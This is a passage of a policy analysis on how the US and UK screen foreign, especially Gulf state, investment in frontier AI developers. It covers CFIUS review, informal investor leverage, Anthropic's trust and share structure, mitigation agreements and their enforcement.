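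The entry also did little to prevent leaks by staff. It exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied places from the rule on deemed exports, so an engineer of any nationality at an American developer could work with the weights without a licence. The June letter, by contrast, cut off all of Anthropic's foreign staff, but Lutnick reversed this for Mythos two weeks later. A strict rule on nationality would be hard to sustain at a company that relies heavily on foreign researchers, most of whom are no threat.

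### Votes, board seats and pressure on management

Defenders of ownership review reply that export law doesn't regulate power over a company. A foreign shareholder can vote for a new director, press the chief executive to shorten safety testing, or argue in the boardroom for selling access to its own government, all without exporting anything. The company would need a licence if it then agreed to send controlled weights to that government, but not if it agreed to release a model two months early.

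The people who run the company can also decide whether an export control applies. Since 4E091 did not cover published weights, a developer could have published its best model without a licence. An investor with enough influence might have persuaded it to do so, and any foreign government could then have lawfully downloaded the weights. As Khawam points out, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

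Commerce could try to require a licence for publication too, but this would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Such protections might well make it harder for officials to stop a release.

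Supporters of export controls can answer that a licence system may also examine owners. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies that wanted pre-approved status to receive advanced chips for their data centres had to pass an ownership test. Officials would look for foreign ownership, control or influence linked to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and would consider the company's financial viability and anything else that showed foreigners could influence its management. The test was in some ways broader than the CFIUS test for control, because it could consider an investor who had no formal rights but whose money the company needed.

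The November 2026 rule also deals with ownership. It directs chip exporters and data centres to check whether people in those countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly.

However, both tests concern companies that receive chips or sell computing power, and neither covers who influences an American developer's decisions about its own models. They also screen mainly for ties to China and other embargoed countries. The United Arab Emirates isn't one of those countries, so Abu Dhabi could pass both tests even if it used a stake in a developer to pursue its own interests.

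## Whether investors can influence a developer without formal rights

A foreign state that owns part of an AI developer may be able to influence it without votes if the developer needs the state's money. This is the first point on which the main views about screening differ. People who think current US review is enough, and those who want officials to clear Gulf capital faster, mostly treat passive investors as harmless because other shareholders can outvote them. People who want wider review suspect that companies defer to whoever funds them. If they are right, the exemption for passive stakes is a serious gap, because it has no dollar limit.

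Influence here means that the developer makes a decision it would not otherwise have made, because of what the investor wants or might do. Regular meetings don't prove influence, and neither does a decision that happens to please an investor. An investor without formal rights could use four channels:

| Channel | What would show influence | Can CFIUS review it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money for the next funding round | A decision that changed after an investor made its money conditional on it | Only if the dependence amounts to control |
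| Contracts beside the investment | Terms that go beyond price and delivery, or supplies that stopped after a refusal | Only if the shares themselves bring control, access, a seat or a say |
| Informal access to executives | Messages in which an investor learned secret methods or shaped a decision | Yes at a TID US business, but mostly for critical technology |
| A threat to sell shares | A threat followed by a concession | No, because CFIUS reviews purchases |

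### Money for the next round

An investor can tell a developer that it will join the next funding round only on certain conditions. Even if the investor says nothing, executives may avoid offending it because they expect to need its money again. This unspoken pressure is much harder to detect because there is no request to find.

Developers need capital. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that most commercial frontier laboratories carry levels of debt, relative to income, that few other industries would tolerate. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's final prospectus puts its contractual commitments at about $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30.

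Anthropic isn't short of money now. It had $131 billion when it filed, and it expects to net about $117 billion from the November share sales. The total is about three and a half times what falls due in the year, but little more than a quarter of the full $900 billion. Revenue will have to cover most of the rest, and if revenue falls short, the company will ask investors for money again.

Anthropic has already changed its policy on investors because it needed capital. It had earlier declined Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told staff in an internal message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that it is difficult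 to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He added that he really wished the company weren't in this position.

The message is good evidence that the need for money changed which investors Anthropic would accept. There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor later changed a decision about Anthropic's models. In May 2026, the month that Emirati and Qatari funds joined a funding round, Anthropic published its policy paper on staying ahead of authoritarian governments. An investor with strong influence over the company would probably have discouraged that. The paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake, but Anthropic could have left it out to protect itself from embarrassment as easily as to protect an investor.

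In principle, CFIUS could treat a company's extreme dependence on an investor as control, but it would have to show that the investor could decide important matters, which is hard if the company can find the money elsewhere. The United Kingdom's test of "material influence" over a company's policy is easier to meet.

### Contracts beside the shares

Anthropic's listing made public some of the best evidence about the bargaining power of investors who are also suppliers. The company filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, goes through the terms:

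- Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".
- Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.
- Amazon's funding depends on milestones too, but Anthropic blacked out the capacity figures behind them.

On $10 billion of notes, the higher Broadcom rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million in the first year, and more later because unpaid interest adds to the debt. A supplier with terms like these can make a breach expensive without owning any shares. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, but that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Most of the terms look like ordinary protection for companies that are lending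 or spending very large sums.

Broadcom, Google and Amazon are American, so foreign investment review doesn't apply to them, but a foreign supplier also bought shares in Anthropic. TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, was one of seven companies that together bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. TSMC makes chips for much of the industry, and Anthropic could run short of computing power if TSMC gave another customer's orders priority. TSMC could do this without owning any shares, so a review of its investment wouldn't prevent it.

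A foreign state could hold several of these positions at once. Its fund could buy a passive stake in a developer while a state-owned company leased the developer a data centre and government ministries bought subscriptions. If the state then wanted a favour, it could delay a permit for the data centre without mentioning the shares. CFIUS would look at the rights attached to the shares, but executives would probably consider the whole relationship.

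An investor can also affect a developer by going to the government. According to Fortune, Amazon's warning about a flaw triggered the June 2026 licence order against Anthropic's models. Amazon had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. This is weak evidence of investor influence, though, because Amazon could have reported the flaw without owning a stake in Anthropic. The warning also put Amazon's own investment at risk, and Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter.

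### Informal access to executives

Large shareholders can usually talk to the people who run a company. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC plans to keep its stake now that Anthropic has listed, so GIC has ordinary reasons to stay in touch with management. Most such conversations concern sales, costs and hiring.

The head of a state fund without formal rights might still call a developer's chief executive every month, learn on one call how the engineers halved their training costs, and argue on the next for an early release. CFIUS could treat both calls as grounds for reviewing the investment if the developer's model were a critical technology, but most models probably aren't, now that the Commerce Department has removed its control on model weights.

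As written, the US rules still cover this channel better than the other three, but officials would struggle to find a case. Calls leave few records that outsiders can see, and both parties have reasons to keep quiet. Investors may also get access through a middleman. An American fund manager promised a potential investor in China visits to SpaceX and a talk with its chief financial officer, access that a passive fund investor has no right to demand.

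### Threats to sell

An investor that is unhappy with a listed company can sell its shares, or threaten to. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which hurts staff who own shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money later. The company does not have to return money it has already raised.

Anthropic's founders have a lot of their own wealth at stake. Each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth nearly $20 billion, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

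Still, one state fund would struggle to move the price for long. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading and lost more than half that gain on the second. If ordinary trading produces swings this large, executives have little reason to panic over one seller. Many large buyers also pay little attention to company policy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted in June that most institutional investors would in effect hold the big AI companies as an index.

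Investors sometimes sell in protest. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in a dispute involving Unilever and its ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's (Fortune, 2026). Unilever could not easily remove some of Ben & Jerry's directors, so the sellers were punishing the parent company for decisions it did not fully control. Investors in an AI developer could face the same problem if they do not choose its board.

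CFIUS has no power to stop a foreign investor from selling to an American, but a sale to a foreign buyer could give that buyer voting rights the seller lacked. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company through Class N shares. If Amazon sold that stake to a foreign fund, the fund would get votes, and CFIUS would have to ask whether the purchase was still passive.

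### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some developers try to limit investors' influence by keeping votes away from them. Anthropic has gone unusually far by having its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors through a special share, the only one in Class T. The trust has five seats, and existing trustees choose new ones. Anthropic says it designed the arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

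*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the company listed, outside investors holding voting preferred shares elected one director and common shareholders elected two. Since the listing, the founders' share has carried enough votes to decide all three seats. According to the registration statement, buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote.

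This is strong protection against a takeover. It also stops an investor from replacing directors who refuse its requests, which is the usual way for shareholders to discipline a board. Since the trustees own no shares, a threat to sell should have little effect on them.

The structure could also help protect model weights. As loops explains, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. If an investor persuaded executives to hand over a copy, the trust could object through the directors it had elected.

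However, the trustees don't negotiate with investors or sign computing contracts. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy under the registration statement. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If executives gave an investor's home government early access to a model, the decision might look like a normal sale, and the trustees might hear of it only afterwards. The directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, so they could conclude in good faith that a large investment justified a small concession.

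The trust is also less secure than its control of the board suggests. The lawyers who helped design it called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Their design gave a supermajority of stockholders a role, and the required majority grew over time. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trustees in the listed company. They own shares, so they have the financial interest that the trustees lack.

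The limit on investors' votes may not last. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A foreign fund with 15% of the Class A shares would have about 7.5% of the general vote while the founders' share exists and 15% after it lapses, without buying more shares. CFIUS could probably act only if the change gave the fund control.

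### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI had a different structure, but it did not protect the board from pressure. Until the company restructured in 2025, the directors of a nonprofit controlled its commercial business, so investors had no power to choose the board. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats, according to Fortune.

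Sam Altman's reinstatement as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 is the best public example of an investor affecting a developer's leadership without a vote. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board at the time, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave unless Altman returned credible.

Altman's return to OpenAI is an ambiguous example of investor influence without formal rights. Employees put most of the pressure on the board, and many had their own reasons to want him back. A rich rival with no stake in OpenAI could also have offered them jobs. Microsoft was both an investor and OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, which probably made its offer more attractive, but nobody can say how the board would have acted without that offer.

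A foreign state fund would find this hard to copy, because it would need a laboratory where hundreds of AI researchers wanted to work. Anthropic has one relevant safeguard, which is that its employees' special voting shares disappear if the holder joins a competitor. A rival therefore cannot gain those votes by hiring Anthropic's staff, though it can still hire them. Anthropic's trust could refuse to dismiss a director or to reinstate an executive under this kind of pressure, but it could not stop staff from leaving.

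### What a stock-market listing changes

A private developer can usually decide who buys its shares. It can ask a fund where its money comes from and reject the investment if the answer is unsatisfactory. Once the developer is publicly listed, a foreign investor can buy shares without its consent. Anthropic kept institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong out of its public offering, but it has much less control over who buys from the original buyers.

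The offering was also too large for the company to know its owners well. It raised $81.31 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). US securities law requires investors to disclose their holdings once they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. If Class A makes up about two-thirds of Anthropic, a state fund could own nearly $50 billion of Class A shares at the offer price before having to disclose its holding under this rule.

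If CFIUS counts votes as the charter does, the founders' share, which protects Anthropic from its shareholders, also roughly doubles the amount of voting stock a foreign investor can hold within the 10% exclusion for passive stakes. All the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so a foreign fund could buy a fifth of them, for about $200 billion, and stay just within the exclusion.

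Informal influence hardly matters for most small holdings, and securities rules restrict executives from giving favoured shareholders important news before everyone else. Holdings deserve attention when they come with a private agreement, as TSMC's purchase did, or when the investor bought them before the listing and may have negotiated rights.

A listing also makes developers less dependent on any one source of money, because they can sell more shares to the public. It requires them to publish contracts that outsiders would otherwise not see. Three weeks before Anthropic filed, loops was still complaining that Anthropic's trust agreement was secret. The exhibits to the filing included agreements with both the trust and the founders.

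### One investor among many

Sceptics doubt that a minority investor can have much leverage over a company that many others want to fund. Anthropic is a good example of such a company. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes "relentless demand" for its $65 billion funding round in May and fierce competition for second-hand shares. If a state fund had withdrawn from that round, another buyer would probably have taken its place.

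By a rough calculation, an investor's withdrawal from a funding round might cost a developer's owners little. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion is raising $65 billion, and a state fund that had promised $5 billion drops out. If others buy the fund's share of the round at the same price, the developer loses nothing. If the developer has to lower its valuation by 2% for the whole round to replace the money, new investors end up with 6.86% of the company instead of 6.74%. That costs the existing owners about $1.2 billion, or just over 0.1% of the value of their shares.

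The US government also has far more leverage over an American developer than any foreign shareholder does. In June 2026, it led Anthropic to switch off two models within a day. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its registration statement that Washington is paying more attention to AI companies' contacts with Chinese state actors and may restrict whom they can serve. An executive who did a secret favour for a foreign state would risk much more than one investor's money.

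The sceptics are probably right about large demands. No sensible chief executive would hand over model weights to keep a $5 billion investor. But even a replaceable investor may have enough leverage to win small concessions. In the example above, the developer might accept any request that cost it less than $1.2 billion, and some requests that matter for national security would cost it almost nothing. It could, for instance, give the fund's home government a new model a month early, or drop an awkward paragraph from a policy paper.

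Investors' influence without formal rights also depends on the developer. Garfinkle had heard that OpenAI's shares were less in demand than Anthropic's on the secondary market. A smaller laboratory with one large backer and six months of cash would be in a much weaker position with its investors than either company, and it might have training methods that a foreign state wanted.

### Evidence that would settle the question

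The most direct evidence would come from the full agreements between developers and their investors, including private letters that grant one investor special terms. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including Google's revenue targets, but CFIUS could ask for complete versions when it reviews a deal. A clause that made money depend on which governments could use a model would be close to proof of investor influence. The absence of such a clause would be weaker evidence against it, because executives might still act on what they expected an investor to want.

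Anthropic's listing provides a way to test for this influence. The company sought Gulf capital despite its own reluctance, but in November 2026 it raised enough to do without any single investor for some time. If it now starts refusing requests from Gulf governments that it used to accept, that would suggest the money had influenced it. Unchanged behaviour towards them would support the sceptics. Researchers could also compare developers with and without Gulf investors, but there are so few frontier developers that the results would be weak evidence.

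Congress could get better evidence by requiring the largest developers to record major investors' requests and their own responses, and to share these records with CFIUS in confidence. The burden would be small because few companies and investors would be involved. A record containing only questions about revenue would strongly support leaving passive stakes alone. The records would still miss decisions that executives make to avoid a request, and officials would probably learn about those only from people who were present when they were made.

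## Whether conditions on a deal hold after it closes

CFIUS can let a risky deal go ahead under a mitigation agreement that, for example, bars the investor from accessing a developer's technical information. The main views about screening differ, secondly, on how far these agreements can be trusted. People who are content with current US review, and people who want officials to clear Gulf money faster, need the conditions to work because they would admit some investors who pose a risk. People who want wider review, or who would rely on export controls, suspect that conditions weaken once the deal has closed and officials have moved on to other cases.

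The usual conditions suit an AI developer fairly well in principle, but there is little public evidence about whether companies comply with them. A passive stake comes with no conditions.

### How CFIUS and the parties reach an agreement

When CFIUS finds a national security risk in a deal, it tells the parties and usually proposes terms. The parties can negotiate, but CFIUS can also impose conditions. It can demand a substantive reply to each proposal in as little as three business days, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

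One or more CFIUS member agencies sign the agreement for the government. The Treasury then appoints itself and at least one other agency to monitor the companies. CFIUS reports that seven agencies signed the 15 agreements that cleared deals from 2025.

The terms depend partly on which agency leads the review. The Pentagon tends to seek guaranteed supplies, while the Justice Department usually leads when the American company holds a lot of sensitive personal data. That could easily include a chatbot developer, which is most likely to count as a TID US business because of its users' health data. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Justice Department has become less insistent on conditions when no party has close ties to China or another country of concern. By its own figures, the department required conditions in only 14%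 of the cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its average over the previous five years. A Gulf fund that persuaded officials it had no close ties to China might now get an observer seat at an AI developer without conditions.

The drafting of conditions has also suffered. Covington describes a loss of experienced staff, a backlog from the government shutdown of February to April 2026, and proposed terms that are less well developed than they used to be. These problems make it harder for officials to work out, perhaps for the first time, how to write conditions for model weights.

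### The usual conditions at an AI developer

Suppose a foreign state fund buys 4% of a chatbot developer and gets an observer seat, and CFIUS finds a risk. Officials could choose from the kinds of condition they used in 2025:

| Condition | What it could mean at the developer | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No transfer of technical information | The fund may not receive weights, code or training methods | Weights |
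| Access for authorized people only | Only named staff may open the systems that hold the weights | Weights |
| Separate networks | Those systems have no connection to computers that the fund or its sister companies run | Weights |
| A government-approved security officer, director or board observer | Someone inside the company watches over compliance | Governance, and weights if the person has power over security |
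| Limits on contact with the investor | Executives clear or record their conversations with the fund | Governance, and to some extent training methods |
| Approval before the stake or its rights grow | The fund needs officials' consent to buy more shares or gain a director | Governance |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Someone acceptable to CFIUS votes the fund's shares | Governance |
| Guaranteed supply to the US government | The developer keeps serving government customers for a set period | Neither |

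The ban on technical transfers is probably the most valuable of these conditions because it can go further than the rules that brought the deal under review. Those rules protect training methods only if the developer's model is a critical technology, but conditions can address any national security risk arising from a deal CFIUS has the power to review. So once the observer seat has triggered a review, officials could bar the fund from learning the developer's methods even if no export control covers them. This partly fills the gap left by the removal of 4E091, the export control on model weights, but only for deals CFIUS can review on other grounds.

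Requiring separate networks would often achieve little, since most shareholders have no connection to a developer's computers. The requirement matters more if the investing state also owns a data centre that the developer rents.

Unlike the other conditions, allowing only named staff to access the model weights would help against thieves with no connection to the investor. It is also the condition a developer would resent most, because many engineers need to work with the weights. A short list of staff would slow research, and a long one would protect the weights much less.

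Limits on contact deal directly with informal calls between investors and executives. If executives had to record each call, officials could at least check what the investor had asked for. The consent requirement can also cover purchases that bring no new rights, which the rule on covered investments leaves out.

A proxy agreement restricts an investor the most, since it takes away the investor's governance rights and leaves only the financial return. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, points out that CFIUS this year named proxy agreements in its annual report for the first time. But a fund that has handed its votes to a proxy can still decline to join the next funding round, and none of the conditions CFIUS lists addresses that.

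The US government can also take a role in the company. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but CFIUS reviewed the deal again under President Trump and accepted an agreement. The government received a "golden share", which requires its consent to specified decisions about U.S. Steel. Dechert thinks golden shares may reappear in other prominent deals, but Kirkland & Ellis warn against treating the case as a template because its path through review was so unusual. At an AI developer, a golden share could let the government stop a foreign owner from moving research abroad. It would also give the government a lasting say in the company, which might worry the developer more than the investor.

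### How often CFIUS sets conditions

CFIUS adopted measures on 25 notices from 2025, about 12% of the total, but not all of these were approvals. Some had temporary conditions while the review continued. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal and still accepted conditions or an agreement. This would make sense at an AI developer, because a fund that saw technical papers before withdrawing still knows what was in them.

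Steptoe's figure for 2025 appears not to be comparable with its figures for earlier years, so it may not support the firm's conclusion that conditions became more common last year. The shares for 2022 (23%), 2023 (21%) and 2024 (9%) appear to cover only deals that CFIUS cleared with an agreement, counting each deal once however often the parties refiled. The 2025 share (12%) covers every kind of measure and every notice.

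Other law firms' summaries of the annual reports allow a fairer comparison. The wider count comes from Hogan Lovells' *Fewer filings and greater attention to enforcement mark the CFIUS CY2023 report* for 2022 and 2023, and from Kirkland & Ellis for 2024. The figures for deals cleared with an agreement come from HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* (2025) for 2022, and from Latham & Watkins for 2023 and 2024.

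| Year | Notices with any measure | Share of all notices | Notices cleared with an agreement | Share of distinct deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 52 | 18% | 41 | 23% |
| 2023 | 43 | 18% | 35 | 21% |
| 2024 | 25 | 12% | 16 | 9% |
| 2025 | 25 | 12% | 15 | 9% |

On either count, conditions became much rarer in 2024 and stayed about as rare in 2025. The drop came in President Biden's last full year in office, so President Trump's 2025 memorandum against burdensome agreements can't have caused it. Officials may have become choosier, or parties may have brought safer deals.

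CFIUS keeps the contents of its agreements secret, so the total doesn't show how many involve AI. A promise to keep supplying the Pentagon with bolts and a complete ban on access to a company's research each count as one agreement.

### Who checks

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, down from 242 a year earlier. Companies submit regular reports, and outside auditors and in-house security officers monitor compliance between reports. Officials also visit companies to interview senior executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and systems, and test who can get into buildings and computers.

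Officials made 40 such visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. If each was to a different company, they covered about one agreement in six, and at that rate would need almost six years to cover them all. An AI developer would replace its best model many times in that period.

Kirkland & Ellis mostly attribute the fall to lapses in government funding, while Covington point to staff turnover and to pauses on spending and travel early in the administration. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes a deliberate retreat from the Biden administration's expansion of oversight. In its figures, visits averaged 39 a year in the other four years of a five-year period, which suggests that 2024 was the exception and that 2025 was a return to the usual low number.

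Officials are also ending more agreements. They terminated eight in 2021, 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. Colin Costello, a lawyer who used to represent the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, told MLex that some old agreements are "zombies" because the original risk has gone or is now covered by other laws. Ending these frees staff to work on the agreements that still matter.

Trump's memorandum calls for conditions that a company can meet by taking concrete actions within a set time. This policy is harder to apply to AI developers. A company can finish selling a sensitive division or moving a server, but it has to keep a shareholder away from its training methods for as long as the shareholder stays, and those methods change every few months. If officials won't accept an open-ended obligation, the main alternatives are to make the investor sell or to allow the investment without that protection.

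The counts of agreements and visits measure monitoring activity but are very little help in judging compliance, since a company that nobody visits may still keep every promise. CFIUS does not publish how many breaches it found in 2025, and Costello said that companies report most violations themselves. Self-reporting can work when a breach leaves a trace, such as a computer log recording that the wrong person opened a file. It works much less well when a breach leaves no trace, as when a board observer describes a training technique over dinner. CFIUS could help by publishing how many breaches its visits uncovered and how many the companies reported first, without naming anyone.

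### What happens after a breach

CFIUS assessed nearly $88 million in penalties in 2024, according to Dechert, and has disclosed none for 2025. Three of the 2024 cases on CFIUS's published list show how conditions might fail at an AI developer.

T-Mobile paid $60 million to settle a case over its failure to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021 and its slowness in reporting some of the incidents. The settlement came about three years after the breach ended.

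In another case, the parties to an acquisition had promised to put certain sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary but failed to do so at closing, which could have given the foreign buyer access to them. The parties accepted an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. An AI developer could make the same mistake more easily, because copies of its weights may be on many machines and missing just one could give the buyer access.

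In the last case, which is the most troubling for governance, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left it without a security director or a working security committee. The penalty was $8.5 million. A foreign shareholder couldn't do this at Anthropic, where the trust chooses most of the directors, but a dominant backer of a small laboratory might be able to.

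Fines of this size would be small for a frontier developer or its largest investors. The T-Mobile penalty, the biggest of the three, equals about 0.16% of what a 4% stake in Anthropic would cost at its $965 billion valuation. The Treasury has since raised the basic maximum from $250,000 to $5 million and changed how it calculates the limit for breaches of agreements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S*. CFIUS's power to revoke the safe harbour and reopen the deal is a more serious threat, because it could lead to a forced sale.

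Even a forced sale can take years. Suirui International did not comply with the 2025 order to give up Jupiter Systems, which it had bought in 2020. The Justice Department sued in February 2026 and called the case the first of its kind. A federal court has granted a preliminary injunction, according to Kirkland & Ellis, and the government will probably win, but the litigation was still going on in September 2026.

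CFIUS responds to some violations with a letter instead of a fine, generally when they are first-time, accidental and unlikely to do harm. One published example is a failure to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. This leniency encourages companies to report their own violations, and it is reasonable for most intellectual property. It is less suitable for training methods, because a single accidental disclosure can give a rival all the information it wanted.

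### Cerebras and G42

No agreement between CFIUS and a leading AI developer appears to be public. The closest case concerns Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, and both companies notified CFIUS. They then changed the shares to non-voting ones and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS had no power to review the revised deal, as NBC Miami and AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) report.

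Despite the change, Cerebras had to delay its stock-market listing, and it did not announce that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee until March 31, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). No conditions are publicly known. CFIUS may have imposed some, or it may simply have accepted the argument about non-voting shares.

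That argument has a weakness, because non-voting shares can sometimes be converted into voting shares. When Cerebras listed in May 2026, it had a class of non-voting shares that convert one for one into voting shares. If G42's shares could also be converted, a condition requiring approval before G42 gained more rights would have been useful.

Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that by December 2025 G42 was no longer listed as an investor in Cerebras. It was still a major customer, and together with a related Emirati university it supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. CFIUS had dealt with a shareholding that G42 soon gave up, while the much larger commercial relationship continued.

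Export law did apply to Cerebras's relationship with the two Emirati customers. Cerebras (2026) told investors that its licences to ship systems to them require both seller and buyer to meet "rigorous security and compliance obligations", and that the licences may be revoked if those obligations are not met. These duties apply whether or not anyone owns shares, but they exist to prevent diversion and abuse of the technology, not to limit the influence of customers who supply most of a company's income.

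One condition did become public in an earlier deal involving G42. AGBI reports that in 2024 G42 had to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it. Because an American company was investing in an Emirati one, the deal is at best a loose guide to what CFIUS would demand of a foreign investor in an American developer. It does suggest that a Gulf company will give up a Chinese partner if it wants the deal enough.

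### Developers that no agreement covers

Even perfectly enforced conditions bind only the parties to a deal that CFIUS can review and finds risky. A foreign fund with a $30 billion passive stake in an AI developer has not agreed to any conditions, and neither has a developer with no foreign shareholders. Two laboratories with equally capable models could therefore have very different security obligations because one of them once gave an observer seat to a foreign fund.

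The law also ties conditions to risks that arise from the deal itself. Officials have good grounds to keep an investor off a developer's network, but much weaker grounds to use the same agreement to make the developer defend its weights against foreign hackers with no link to the investor. A developer that wants the money quickly might agree to such a term, but this would be an inconsistent way to set security standards for an industry.

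More AI companies may come under agreements with CFIUS in future. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that the committee looks hardest at AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Personal data already has broader protection under the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect in 2025 and aims to keep foreign adversaries away from bulk sensitive data about Americans. Covington expects that the program could make CFIUS conditions unnecessary in some cases. No comparable program exists for model weights, so a developer's duty to protect them from a foreign state can still depend on whether that state, or a fund it owns, has bought a stake that CFIUS can review.

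## How the United Kingdom screens AI investments

Much of the argument over CFIUS is about how large a foreign stake officials can safely ignore. Since January 2022, the United Kingdom has required investors in sensitive sectors to report a purchase that takes them past 25% of a company. Ministers may also review a smaller stake if it brings influence.

The compulsory rule, which applies to stakes above a quarter, hardly matters for the largest AI developers because few state funds could afford a stake that size. The power to review smaller stakes matters much more. Ministers can also review a licence to use a model's weights when the licensee acquires no shares. US investment review generally does not cover such licences.

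### When a buyer must notify

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSI Act), a buyer needs the government's approval before it gains control of a company that does certain kinds of work in the UK. The government has listed 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, defence and energy. In these sectors a buyer must notify if the deal:

- takes its shares or votes from 25% or less to more than 25%;
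- takes them from 50% or less to more than 50%;
- takes them from below 75% to 75% or more;
- gives it enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs.

An investor that increases its stake must notify the government only if the increase crosses an ownership threshold, so a fund that goes from 26% to 49% need not notify again unless it gains the power to pass or block a resolution. If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void, though the government can validate it afterwards.

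The NSI Act counts shares and votes separately, so mandatory notification covers some passive investors. A fund that buys 30% of the share capital of a company in a listed sector must notify the government even if those shares carry no votes. In US law, the 25% test for state investors counts only votes.

Investors may be able to get around this, because the Act measures share capital by the nominal (face) value of the shares, not the price paid. Suppose a company's founders hold 700 shares with a face value of £1 each, and a fund buys 300 non-voting shares with a face value of 10p each. The fund may be entitled to 30% of the profits, but it holds only about 4% of the share capital.

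British buyers must notify the government too, and they took part in 72% of the notifications it accepted in the year to March 2026, according to *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters. Including them has an advantage over the American system, though it seems wasteful for a law aimed largely at hostile states. A Chinese state body that buys 30% of a British AI company through a London shell company has to notify just as it would under its own name, even if the seller believes the buyer is British. Officials then get a chance to ask who is behind the purchase. A buyer of 10% doesn't have to notify, so the rule doesn't catch hidden owners with small stakes.

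### The power to call in smaller stakes

Ministers can "call in" a deal for a full national security assessment, even if the parties did not have to notify the government. To do so, ministers must reasonably suspect that someone has gained control of a company, or is about to, and that this may put national security at risk.

For this purpose, control includes the ability "materially to influence the policy" of the company. The NSI Act sets no minimum shareholding for material influence, and HSF Kramer's *Updated UK National Security Act 2021* (2021) points out that a small one can be enough. But an investor who gains only material influence has no duty to notify. The investor, the seller or the company can submit a voluntary notice, or the investor can proceed without one and risk government scrutiny.

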